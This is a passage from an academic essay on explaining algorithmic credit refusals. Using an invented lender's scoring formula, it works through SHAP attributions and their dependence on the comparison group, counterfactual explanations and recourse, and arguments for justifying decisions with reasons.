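The average applicant at the invented lender earns 3,500 euros a month and has one open debt and nine years of credit history, which gives a score of 20 + 35 − 5 + 18 = 68. Changing the income to the refused applicant's 3,000 euros lowers the score by 5 to 63. Adding the second debt lowers it by another 5 to 58, and cutting the history to five years lowers it by 8 to 50. With three features, the four possible groups S for income have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The income change lowers the score by 5 in every group, so income's attribution is −5. The three attributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, here −18.

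The averaging makes a difference only when features interact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example on a scale where higher numbers mean more risk. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Whichever of the two interacting features comes later in an order gets all 4 points, so each averages 2 across the orders. A letter limited to two reasons would therefore list the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting just one of the interacting features would remove 4 points, more than correcting either feature in the letter.

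Ranking features by what happens when each is corrected alone fails in other cases. If the model imposes a penalty when either of two features is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither feature would get any blame. Shapley's rule divides the blame sensibly in that case, and Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement for it. They ask lenders to justify using shares of blame to decide what an applicant should hear first.

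The calculation also takes much more computation as features are added. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) needed 64 runs of the model for each comparison applicant with only six groups of features. Each additional feature doubles the number, so thirty features would take more than a billion runs. Software for large models therefore relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

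### Compared with whom?

The first step of SHAP has a large effect on the result. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who only just got the loan, with an income of 4,000 euros, two debts and five years of history. That person scores 60. The attributions are now −10 for income and 0 for everything else. The main reason for the refusal has changed from credit history to income, although the applicant, the formula and the decision are the same.

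Other people also score exactly 60, and they give other answers:

| Comparison | Income (thousands), debts, years | Score | Income | Debts | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 3.5, 1, 9 | 68 | −5 | −5 | −8 |
| Borderline, higher income | 4, 2, 5 | 60 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline, no debts | 3, 0, 5 | 60 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Borderline, longer history | 3, 2, 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

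Averaging over the three borderline applicants would give each feature about −3.3, so none would be the main reason. Every row is arithmetically correct, but each is the answer to a different contrastive question of the kind Miller describes. Readers therefore can't tell what an attribution explains unless they know which comparison it uses.

The choice of comparison applicant can hide a mistake in the lender's file. A refused applicant may have paid off two debts that the file still lists. If the lender compares this person with the borderline applicant who has a higher income and also has two debts, it will give income as the only reason for the refusal. The refused applicant then has no reason to check the debts in the file.

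In a more realistic model, Sudjianto and Burakov found that the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason for a refusal more than the model's errors did. They simulated credit records, trained a model on them, and set a threshold that refused the riskiest 20 percent. They then explained a sample of refusals twice. The first explanation compared each refused applicant with 50 random people who had barely passed, and the second with the 50 who were most similar to the applicant according to the model, also drawn from those who had barely passed. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of the refused applicants. To test the effect of the model's errors, they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation. The leading reason stayed the same for about 93 percent.

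In the most striking case, chosen for that reason, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available credit. Late payments explained the entire gap between the applicant and the random group, but credit use became the main reason when the comparison was with the similar group, whose members had all paid late at some point. The 32 percent figure comes from simulated data and would differ at a real bank. But both groups consisted of people who had barely passed the threshold, so an instruction to compare with borderline applicants does not by itself determine the explanation.

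At present the lender chooses the comparison. The sample letter for credit scoring tells people that they did not score well "compared with other applicants", without specifying which ones. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022), a proposal by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, discusses several possible comparisons. It illustrates its method with an imaginary person who has a better value than three quarters of people on every feature.

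Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the refused applicant with someone close to the approval threshold instead. A refusal letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and a borderline applicant has just met the standard for approval. The first method in the official commentary also uses such people. This seems right, because a refused borrower wants to know why they were not an acceptable risk, and a comparison with an excellent applicant explains only why they were not an excellent one. The letter might cite their income because it is lower than the excellent applicant's, even if many people with the same income get loans.

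The lender must still choose which borderline applicants to use for comparison, and if it chooses case by case, it can pick whichever reason is hardest to dispute. The commentary doesn't require it to disclose its choice. A regulator could remove most of the temptation by fixing the comparison group in advance and requiring the letter to describe it. Applicants could then ask for a different comparison, such as with a colleague who got the loan. The invented lender could answer with one subtraction per feature.

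### What a list of factors leaves out

Even with the best comparison, a letter that says only "income" does not give the income that would have been enough, the points that income contributed, or the threshold. The Court of Justice wants people to understand the procedure that a company applied to their data, and nobody could reconstruct the lender's formula from one or two nouns. A list of adverse factors also leaves out favourable features. In the simulated case above, late payments accounted for more than the whole gap because other parts of the record partly made up for them. The applicant would never learn this from such a list.

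The letter also omits the figures that the lender used. An applicant who reads "open debts" can at least check them, but one who reads "income" will not discover that the file has the debts wrong too. Colorado will close this gap from 1 January 2027, when its amended AI law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

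A list of the main factors does not justify using them. Regulation B expressly lets a lender cite the age of a car without showing how it relates to repayment. An American refusal letter would not have helped the person who asked SCHUFA about their flat, because the lender could have given "length of residence" as a reason without explaining it.

The most serious omission concerns discrimination, which the letters are partly meant to prevent. A lender that refuses people because of their race would have to lie about its reasons, which the rule forbids. But a model can also disadvantage a group through features that correlate with race. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter that cites "rental history" would then be accurate without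 revealing the discrimination. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues pointed out that some discrimination appears only in statistics about many decisions, and that testing for it requires collecting the sensitive information that lenders would otherwise leave out. Under the April 2026 rule, however, the CFPB no longer uses such statistical analyses to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government reports in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

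## What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision. For example, it can give the income that would have been enough, where a list of factors might only name income. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation for credit profiles. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that institutions give such explanations to anyone who asks, after both good and bad decisions, even when the law doesn't require it.

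### Three aims and a closed model

Wachter and colleagues start from the reasons a person subject to a decision might want an explanation, which are to understand why it came out as it did, to contest it, or to find out what to change to get a better result from the current model. They hold that none of these aims requires an account of the model's inner workings. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough can check whether the lender has the right income on file, and can judge whether a pay rise next month makes it worth reapplying. The applicant can do both without knowing how the model came to treat income as relevant, though that may be worth knowing.

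The case for counterfactuals is partly practical. People can hold about seven items in working memory, so the three authors doubted that anyone could explain the logic of a model with millions of parameters to a layperson. A counterfactual also reveals little about the formula and nothing about other customers, which makes a dispute over trade secrets less likely. And the lender can test a counterfactual by running the model on the changed figures, whereas a simple formula fitted around one case only approximates the model.

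The philosophical argument for counterfactual explanations comes from the theory of knowledge. A fact helps explain someone's belief if they would give up the belief were the fact different, even if the fact isn't a good reason for the belief. Wachter and her co-authors give the example of a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she were a Leo, he would not trust her" could be a correct explanation of his trust, though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. A counterfactual about a loan likewise describes how the model responds to a feature, and that feature may be a bad reason for the decision.

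### How the search works

The idea is to find an imaginary applicant who gets the desired score and differs as little as possible from the real one. In symbols, the search looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The real applicant's features are x, and the imaginary applicant's are x′. The model's score for the imaginary applicant is f(x′), and y′ is the target score, which is 60 in the loan case. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. The last term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two applicants. The computer finds the best x′ for a given λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. It does this from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck on a poor solution.

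The distance needs a common unit for euros, debts and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature k, this measure divides the size of the change by the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half of all applicants fall, so changes in features that vary a lot between people count for less.

Suppose this deviation is 500 euros for income, one for debts and four years for credit history. Earning 1,000 euros more or clearing both debts is then a distance of 2, while five more years of credit history is 1.25, so the search would pick the credit history. If the formula squared each term before adding them, the search would spread the change across all three features. The applicant would learn that they needed 219 euros more income, 0.44 fewer debts and 2.8 more years of credit history. Without the squares, the search tends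 to change only one or two features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

Wachter and her co-authors tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. With an unsuitable distance, the search produced grade averages of 8.4 and minus 1.6. With the distance above, it gave sensible exam scores and also changed the race of both black students in the sample to white. This is evidence that the model's predictions depend on race, which a list of adverse factors might never reveal. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, since the search may have found a smaller change that did not involve race.

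### Three true answers

The refused applicant, who scored 50, could have reached 60 in at least three ways. The last two columns give the distance of each change for two pools of applicants. The first is the pool just described. In the second, incomes vary more (a deviation of 1,000 euros) and credit histories vary less (two years).

| Change | Score | Distance, first pool | Distance, second pool |
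|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 3,000 to 4,000 euros | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Open debts from two to none | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Credit history from five to ten years | 60 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

All three statements are true, but they suggest very different actions. One applicant might look for a better-paid job, another might spend their savings on the debts, and a third might do nothing for five years. A combination would also work, such as 500 euros more and one debt fewer. Someone has to choose which change to report, and the nearest one can be calculated only after someone has chosen how to measure distance. For the same applicant and formula, the nearest change is the one that takes five years in the first pool and the pay rise in the second.

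Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a lender's data doesn't show how hard a change would be for a particular borrower. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with 5,000 dollars of income, and a competitor's with 10,000. They identify three further assumptions. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, but a new job also resets the length of employment, which the model may count too. Another is that the advice affects nothing else in the person's life. Someone may need a new job for its health insurance, even if staying in the old one would help them get the loan.

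The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, has only two outcomes, and never penalises progress in the recommended direction. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer in their job could wait too long. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or rejecting applications, so a borrower might follow the advice and qualify only for an expensive loan, without learning what a cheap one required.

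### From a counterfactual to recourse

Recourse requires more than a true counterfactual, because the person must also be able to make the change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines it as the ability to change a model's decision by altering features that can be changed. A person can't change their age, for instance, and can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The paper's program searches only permitted changes and lists options, any one of which would be enough to change the decision. In the paper's example, a person refused credit could cut their credit cards from five to three, reduce their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account.

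The program can also prove that no permitted change would work. The method of Wachter and colleagues can't, because its search can fail even when such a change exists. The proof matters because even a transparent formula can leave people without recourse. If the invented lender took 50 points off the score of everyone over 60, an older applicant could understand the rule but do little about it.

Ustun and colleagues add that their lists do not reflect the principal reasons for a decision. The easiest thing to change may have played little part in the refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions* warns that a counterfactual could persuade people that the outcome was under their control when it depended largely on something they could not change. *From Explanation to Recommendation* accordingly treats recourse as a problem of recommendation, not explanation. That seems right, and it means an institution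 can't fulfil a duty to explain just by giving good advice.

Changing one feature of a person's circumstances tends to change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves people if their salary plus five times their bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 falls short by 25,000. The obvious counterfactual changes only the salary, raising it to 100,000. But if people save 30 percent of what they earn, a raise to 85,000 also adds 3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The counterfactual raise of 25,000 is therefore two and a half times the 10,000 the applicant needs.

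Following the advice can also fail because of side effects. Suppose the invented lender measures credit history from the oldest account still open, and the applicant's two debts are their only accounts. Paying off both adds ten points but also erases five years of credit history, which subtracts ten. The applicant has followed a true counterfactual and still scores 50. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, a person who changes only the listed features is guaranteed to reach the state the counterfactual describes only if those features affect no others.

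Their alternative, causal recourse, searches for the easiest action instead of the nearest imaginary applicant. It works out how each action would change all the features, then runs the model on the result. This requires knowing how the features influence one another, and Wachter and her co-authors had set causal models aside because such models are hard to build and explain. Their decision to treat features as independent also makes sense when the aim is to find mistakes. If the lender's file wrongly lists two debts, correcting the entry does not alter the applicant's income or history. The simple counterfactual is therefore more useful for checking a file than for planning the next two years.

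### Why a way back matters

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, explain why people need more than a description of what went wrong. People make plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone takes out a loan to buy a car, needs the car to reach a better job, and needs the job to support a family. If a lender refuses the loan, the rest of the plan is at risk. People can plan this way only if they can expect to recover from setbacks, whether or not those setbacks occur. Recourse is therefore valuable even to people whom no lender has refused, much as a friend's loyalty is valuable before one needs it. An argument from dignity can support the same conclusion, since many accounts of dignity rest on a person's capacity to direct their own life.

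This is a strong argument for recourse, but a single counterfactual is often not enough to provide it. Two pieces of advice can each be sound and still be incompatible. In an example from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, research universities tell an academic to publish more, while small colleges tell the same academic to teach more. Advice can also be so burdensome that it mainly encourages people to blame themselves. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest limiting how burdensome an institution's recommendations may be, and warning people frankly when even the easiest option exceeds that limit. Counting those warnings would show how many people have no realistic way to get a different decision.

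They also propose wording that separates recourse from contestation. The letter would list the changes needed and tell people to appeal if they already meet those conditions, or otherwise to make the changes by a given date. Recourse assumes the refusal is correct, while contestation assumes it is mistaken, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

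### Advice taken on authority

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk disputes that such advice makes people freer, concluding that "empowering subjection is still subjection". A correct counterfactual gives someone the power to reach a goal, but they learn too little to judge the reasons behind the decision or the reliability of the procedure. They can only take the advice or leave it. If the goal is important, they have little choice, which gives the institution power over how they live.

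Her main example is child protection, where agencies already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. She imagines such a system telling parents what they must do to keep their child, such as stop drinking or move house. Caseworkers already make similar demands, but parents can argue with a caseworker, whose demands are also more likely to make sense to them. Counterfactuals also place responsibility on the individual, because they present the refusal as the result of something about the person and leave the system's standards unquestioned.

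Pamuk's objection is weaker against a lender with many competitors than against the state, and she accepts that a complete set of counterfactuals need not be a problem. She objects mainly to selecting only some of them. *The Hidden Assumptions* describes the same danger in lending, where a company could report whichever change leads to its most profitable interest rate. To learn which change suits an applicant, a well-meaning lender would have to ask about their health, family and plans, which would invade their privacy in order to support their autonomy.

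One reply is to report several counterfactuals and let the person choose, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. Another is to offer an interactive tool for trying out changes, as some credit companies already do. Both reduce the institution's control, but they also reveal how the model works. An applicant who knows that the formula is a weighted sum can work out from the three changes in the table that 1,000 euros counts as much as two debts or five years, which is enough to predict every decision the lender makes. Companies that want to keep their models secret will therefore resist both.

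Barocas and colleagues would at least make institutions disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's, to give advice in the recipient's interest. Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems to the public instead.

### Whether the advice still holds

Even well-chosen advice can fail if the model has changed by the time the person reapplies. Institutions retrain their models regularly, and *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies which found that retraining can invalidate earlier advice even when the data stay the same.

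König and colleagues also consider the possibility that the advice itself causes the change. In their example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected candidate could be advised to pursue either. A degree teaches people to program, so it should go on predicting ability. But software can fake activity on GitHub, and if many candidates use it, activity will stop predicting ability. The next version of the model will give it no weight, and candidates who followed the advice to increase their activity will be rejected again.

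The invented lender has the same weakness. Applicants can merge two debts into one without reducing the total they owe. If thousands did so, the number of open debts would become a worse guide to repayment, and a retrained formula might take off fewer points for each debt.

The group compared three kinds of advice. Ordinary counterfactuals often failed once applicants had acted on them and the model had been refitted. Causal recourse, which accounts for side effects but still aims at a more favorable prediction, often failed too. Advice aimed at making the person more likely to succeed at the job or repay the loan stayed valid across a wide range of settings. It recommends only changes to causes of the outcome, so someone has to know what those causes are. The result also counts against Pamuk's claim that people who comply with an algorithm's advice make it more accurate, since they make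 it less accurate when they change only the indicator.

When people compete for limited places, someone can also do everything asked of them and still be rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) describes four candidates for two places. The two who miss out learn that the cutoff was 0.51, and both raise their scores to about that level. In the next round they compete with two newcomers, one of whom scores higher than they do, so one of the original two is rejected again.

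Ceccon and colleagues propose a program that learns what score to recommend from many simulated rounds of applications. Its advice is meant to remain good for a set period, so that people can take their time. A higher target makes success more likely for those who reach it, but fewer people reach it. In simulations, the program balanced these two effects much better than existing methods did. However, the simulated features did not influence one another, so the tests did not include the side effects that Karimi and his co-authors describe.

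An institution could instead promise to honour its advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest a contract that guarantees the result to anyone who meets the stated terms within a fixed period. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add a rule from European criminal law that the milder of the old and new laws applies. If the invented lender raised its threshold to 65, the applicant who had reached 4,000 euros would still get the loan. If it lowered the threshold to 55, 3,500 euros would be enough.

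Such a promise protects the applicant better than any prediction about future models, but it burdens the lender or other applicants. A lender that had recommended having fewer debts would have to accept people who had merely merged theirs, so it has a reason to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely. Where places are limited, honouring old advice also means turning away new applicants. In the example with two places, keeping the promise to both returning candidates would exclude the newcomer with the highest score.

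## The reasons that justify the decision

Telling applicants what to change does not justify the lender's rule. An applicant refused because of a short credit history may ask why a short history should count against anyone. The lender could answer that past borrowers with short histories repaid less often, or that a short history gives it too little information to judge the applicant. The applicant could dispute either answer by pointing out that they have never missed a payment. Several philosophers and lawyers think that an explanation is meaningful only if it gives people reasons why the decision, or the rule behind it, is right, so that they can dispute those reasons.

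The reasons that justify a decision are normative reasons, and the invented lender's formula doesn't contain any. It adds two points for each year of credit history, but someone could read the whole formula without learning why a year should be worth two points, or any points at all.

### Informed self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to the reasons that justify a decision. In her argument, a right is a restriction on what decision-makers may do. The restriction must protect an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that everyone could reasonably accept.

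The interest in this case is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to have a say in the rules, hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, and plan one's life around the rules. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this. Nobody tells him what he is accused of or how the court works, so he cannot show that he is innocent, and he could not have avoided arrest by behaving differently. The interest is especially important when an institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid it, because those at the top have power over people whose interests they do not fully know. Private companies can count as such institutions if they control something people need on fair terms, such as credit.

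Opacity threatens this interest. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers that the city used in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex, and the company that developed it kept it proprietary. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues the city had fired, asked how officials could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". Without an explanation, a teacher cannot argue that the measure is bad, show that it was miscalculated, or work out how to do better next year. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to bureaucracies without computers, which can be just as opaque.

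The proposed remedy is a rule-based normative explanation, which gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it to the case. People need this to have a say and to hold anyone to account. For example, US agencies publish their reasons with a proposed rule before inviting comments, because few members of the public could otherwise say anything useful about questions such as how internet providers should treat data.

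A rule-based causal explanation helps people plan by combining the rule with general knowledge of what causes the outcome the institution cares about. The invented lender would tell applicants what tends to make people better at repaying loans, and which of those things its rule rewards. This part of the proposal fits König and colleagues' finding that advice stays valid when it makes people more likely to repay.

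One could object that people need evidence of wrongdoing more than they need reasons. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. No employer gave him an explanation, but the test result was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency.

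Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most applicants in Behm's position would never have complained. People without such help who learn that they were rejected for a job because of their credit score usually don't know what the employer took the score to show. Some employers treat it as a sign of trustworthiness, which it probably isn't, but an applicant can challenge that reason only after hearing it. The reply is convincing, but it supports expert help at least as much as explanations, since Behm's father managed without an explanation.

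The last step of the argument, which concerns the burden on institutions, also relies on expert help. An accurate explanation may be too complicated to understand, and simplifying it may make it too crude to use. Tailoring explanations to each person would avoid this problem, but institutions would have to collect extensive data about everyone and document every detail of their decisions. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe only a high-level description of their rules and the reasons for them, along with free access to experts who help people use that description. A lender could keep a complex model and explain it with simpler rules that approximate it.

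The experts would do what welfare caseworkers do. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which paper or signature was missing. Someone who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

Vredenburgh accepts that even this kind of description may be impossible for some models. An institution must not use such a model, she argues, to distribute serious harms or things to which people are entitled if those people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules. Because she treats credit as an entitlement, a lender might have to give up a more accurate model, which would be a real loss for borrowers whom that model would have approved.

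### What the powerful owe the public

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the person the decision is about. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, holds that those who exercise power owe explanations mainly to the political community. Even someone who uses power for good ends must follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. Both conditions require publicity, which means reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the powerful meet them.

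Lazar imagines a town that secretly uses a computer to appoint a thousand special litter constables and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The appointment may be real, but the passer-by cannot tell this constable from an impostor, and it is doubtful that the order gives them any reason to obey.

Publicity also exposes rules that an institution should never have applied. Australia's "Robodebt" system assumed that people earned their annual income evenly across the year, and sent them notices to repay benefits on that basis. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when they claimed benefits. The system would assign them 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those without earnings, and calculate that they owed money. Lazar cites the case because an explanation revealed that the government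 should never have applied this rule. Vredenburgh draws the more practical lesson that people could correct mistaken debts once they knew the general method, without learning how the system had handled their own case.

Lazar's argument gives a refused borrower a weaker claim to an explanation than Vredenburgh's does. A private lender acts with the community's permission rather than in its name, so Lazar requires it to show that it is authorised but leaves open whether it must meet all the procedural standards. Lazar also allows the explanation to go only to the public's representatives if giving it to everyone would help people game the system.

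Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems and thinks proper procedure is not enough. Such a justification covers what officials designed the system to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. Officials must present the justification in terms the public can understand. Citizens then judge it by standards they settle through politics, as they would judge a new budget.

One of Pamuk's cases is the algorithm that replaced A-level exams, the British school-leaving exams, when the government cancelled them during the Covid-19 pandemic. It assigned grades using each school's past results and the pupils' rank within their school, without machine learning. Almost 40 percent of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost most. A counterfactual explanation for such a pupil would have been that a higher rank would have led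 to a better grade. The explanation that mattered to the public was the government's account of its aims, which were to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to earlier years. People could connect these choices to the harm to state schools. They protested, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

According to Pamuk, the algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground, so it met Lazar's criteria. People condemned it because it favoured private schools, and that objection is a political judgement. The case also shows that a justification can be useful to the public because it fails to persuade them.

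The invented lender's formula has a similar effect. Anyone who earns 3,000 euros or less and has under five years of credit history scores below 60 and is refused, even without debts. For example, a 22-year-old who earns 3,000 euros and opened a first account at 18 gets 20 + 30 + 8 = 58. Each of these applicants would read that their credit history was short, but no single letter would reveal the pattern. To justify the system as a whole, the lender would have to admit that it refuses everyone on a modest income who is new to borrowing, and defend that policy.

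### Duties to give reasons in public law

Public authorities had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used algorithms. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on the European Union's version of this duty, calls it a pillar of administrative law and points out that such controls on public power developed around human decision-makers. An English legal textbook that Vredenburgh cites gives two justifications for the duty. Reasons help others predict what an authority will decide, and they let the person affected know whether there are grounds for an appeal. These justifications correspond to planning and holding to account.

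An authority's duty to give reasons still applies when it uses a calculation. The lawyers Maxwell and Tomlinson report a 2010 case about a London council that used a mathematical tool to set people's care budgets. The English Court of Appeal held that the council's duty to give reasons required it to publish and explain the tool. The judges acknowledged the burden but said that "it is what simple fairness requires". In public law, then, giving reasons can include explaining the procedure as well as defending the result, which is more than some advocates of justification ask for.

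Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, expects that well-built automated systems could make the duty to give reasons easier to meet, because they can leave a record for later review. But a record of steps does not show that the steps were right. Generative AI may offer officials a quick way to fill this gap. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) notes that it may reliably produce reasons for recommendations that overworked decision-makers then rubber-stamp, and asks whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate. If nobody considers the reasons before signing them, the duty to give reasons does little to control how officials use their power.

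These duties bind public authorities, but some European rules impose part of them on private lenders. Górski quotes guidance that an organisation making automated decisions should tell people why it considers its categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive also requires lenders to rely on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, so far as it is necessary and proportionate. A borrower in the European Union who asks why a short history should count can therefore appeal to a legal standard, and it would be a weak answer for the lender to say only that the history was useful to its model.

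### Justification in place of explanation

Some recent papers go further and argue that a justification should replace an explanation of the model. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) maintains that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Understanding isn't necessary for trust, since people trust paracetamol although scientists still don't fully know how it works. Understanding isn't sufficient either. If a simple and otherwise fair system for allocating organs cut patients' chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, anyone who understood the system would trust it less.

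Babic and colleagues draw their main analogy with appeal judges, who normally ask whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and don't investigate what really moved the judge. A patient low on the waiting list for a kidney should likewise hear a moral argument, which might refer to need, the chance of a successful transplant, expected survival and a commitment never to consider race. They leave open whether a justification should defend the process, the resulting distribution, or both. In their extreme example, fifty healthy black patients in their twenties all rank below fifty white patients in their fifties in poor health. That ranking looks indefensible, but someone might defend it if it came from a fair lottery. Babic and colleagues doubt that a lottery is an acceptable way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances.

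Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to write justifications. A machine can find out what most people believe, but this doesn't settle what is right. Slavery, for example, was wrong however many people supported it. Savulescu takes a different approach in another paper, written with Muralidharan, *All you need is…. justification* (2026). They define justifiability as the algorithm's own ability to provide an understanding of why its decision is correct, and argue that this serves fairness, trust, contestation and planning better than transparency does.

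In *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu describe how such a system might work in medicine. An opaque algorithm would make the decision, and a second one would then generate a medical justification. They note that similar software already exists for pictures, where one algorithm identifies a bird as a Western grebe and another supplies the justification. Anyone who knows grebes can check that result. A program that writes justifications for loan refusals is more worrying, because it could produce a plausible reason for almost any refusal, including a mistaken one.

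Górski reaches a similar position from law, using a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. Technical explanations of models cover only the first. A lender's justification should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, with an argument that connects them to the result. Polish courts may consult experts, but they cannot justify a ruling just by stating that an expert has decided the matter. A bank that relies on an outside credit score should meet the same standard. Unlike Babic and his co-authors, Górski thinks that language models, supported by a set of logical rules, could in principle write these justifications.

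Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, propose adding justifications to descriptions of the model. These justifications should state the values behind a system, include arguments from several sides, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the person. One of their examples, about a system that Austria's employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects, gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone. This is more candid than most institutions would like to be, and it gives the person material for a complaint.

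The proposals would lead to different additions to the sentence "your credit history is short".

| Proposal | What the lender would add |
|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | Its general rule on credit history, the reasons for it, and what helps people repay |
| Pamuk | A public defence of the formula's aims and of its effect on people new to borrowing |
| Babic and colleagues | A moral argument, written by a person, that this way of distributing loans is fair |
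| Muralidharan and Savulescu | An account, supplied by the model, of why refusing this applicant is correct |
| Górski | The facts in the file, the relevant law, and the argument from these to the refusal |
| Kolářová and Schmude | A description of the scoring, with arguments for and against counting credit history |

### Sound reasons and what actually happened

A lender can give a sound justification for a decision it made on other grounds. Suppose it raised its threshold to 60 to get rid of customers from a poor district, where many people have short credit histories. It could still truthfully tell rejected applicants that people with short histories default more often. The applicants would hear a good reason for the refusal without learning the lender's actual reason.

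The comparison with appeal judges suggests that this doesn't matter, but Babic and colleagues weaken the analogy by conceding in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. Appeal judges can usually ignore motives because they have a full trial record and because other rules deal with corrupt judges, whereas a refused borrower has only the letter.

Vredenburgh replies that motives are hard to establish from a single case anyway, so the law relies on patterns. US guidance from 1979 treats a hiring procedure as suspect if it selects members of a protected group at 80 percent or less of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, and the employer has to justify its procedure. This works if somebody collects the figures and acts on them. American borrowers can rely on it less, because the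 CFPB has stopped using such statistics to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Lazar's better answer is that a justification shows only that a decision was permissible, while people also need to know how the powerful reached it and whether they had the authority to make it. People may need this most when the decision was unjustified, because no sound justification exists and only an account of what happened will expose the fault.

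Outsiders can still test a justification by applying it to other people. If the lender claims that five years of credit history is too short for a loan, it has to explain why it approves someone with the same history, the same two debts and an income of 4,000 euros. It could answer that a higher income makes up for a short history, which is a different justification and a more accurate one. An institution that has to apply its stated reasons consistently in later cases will find it harder to invent them.

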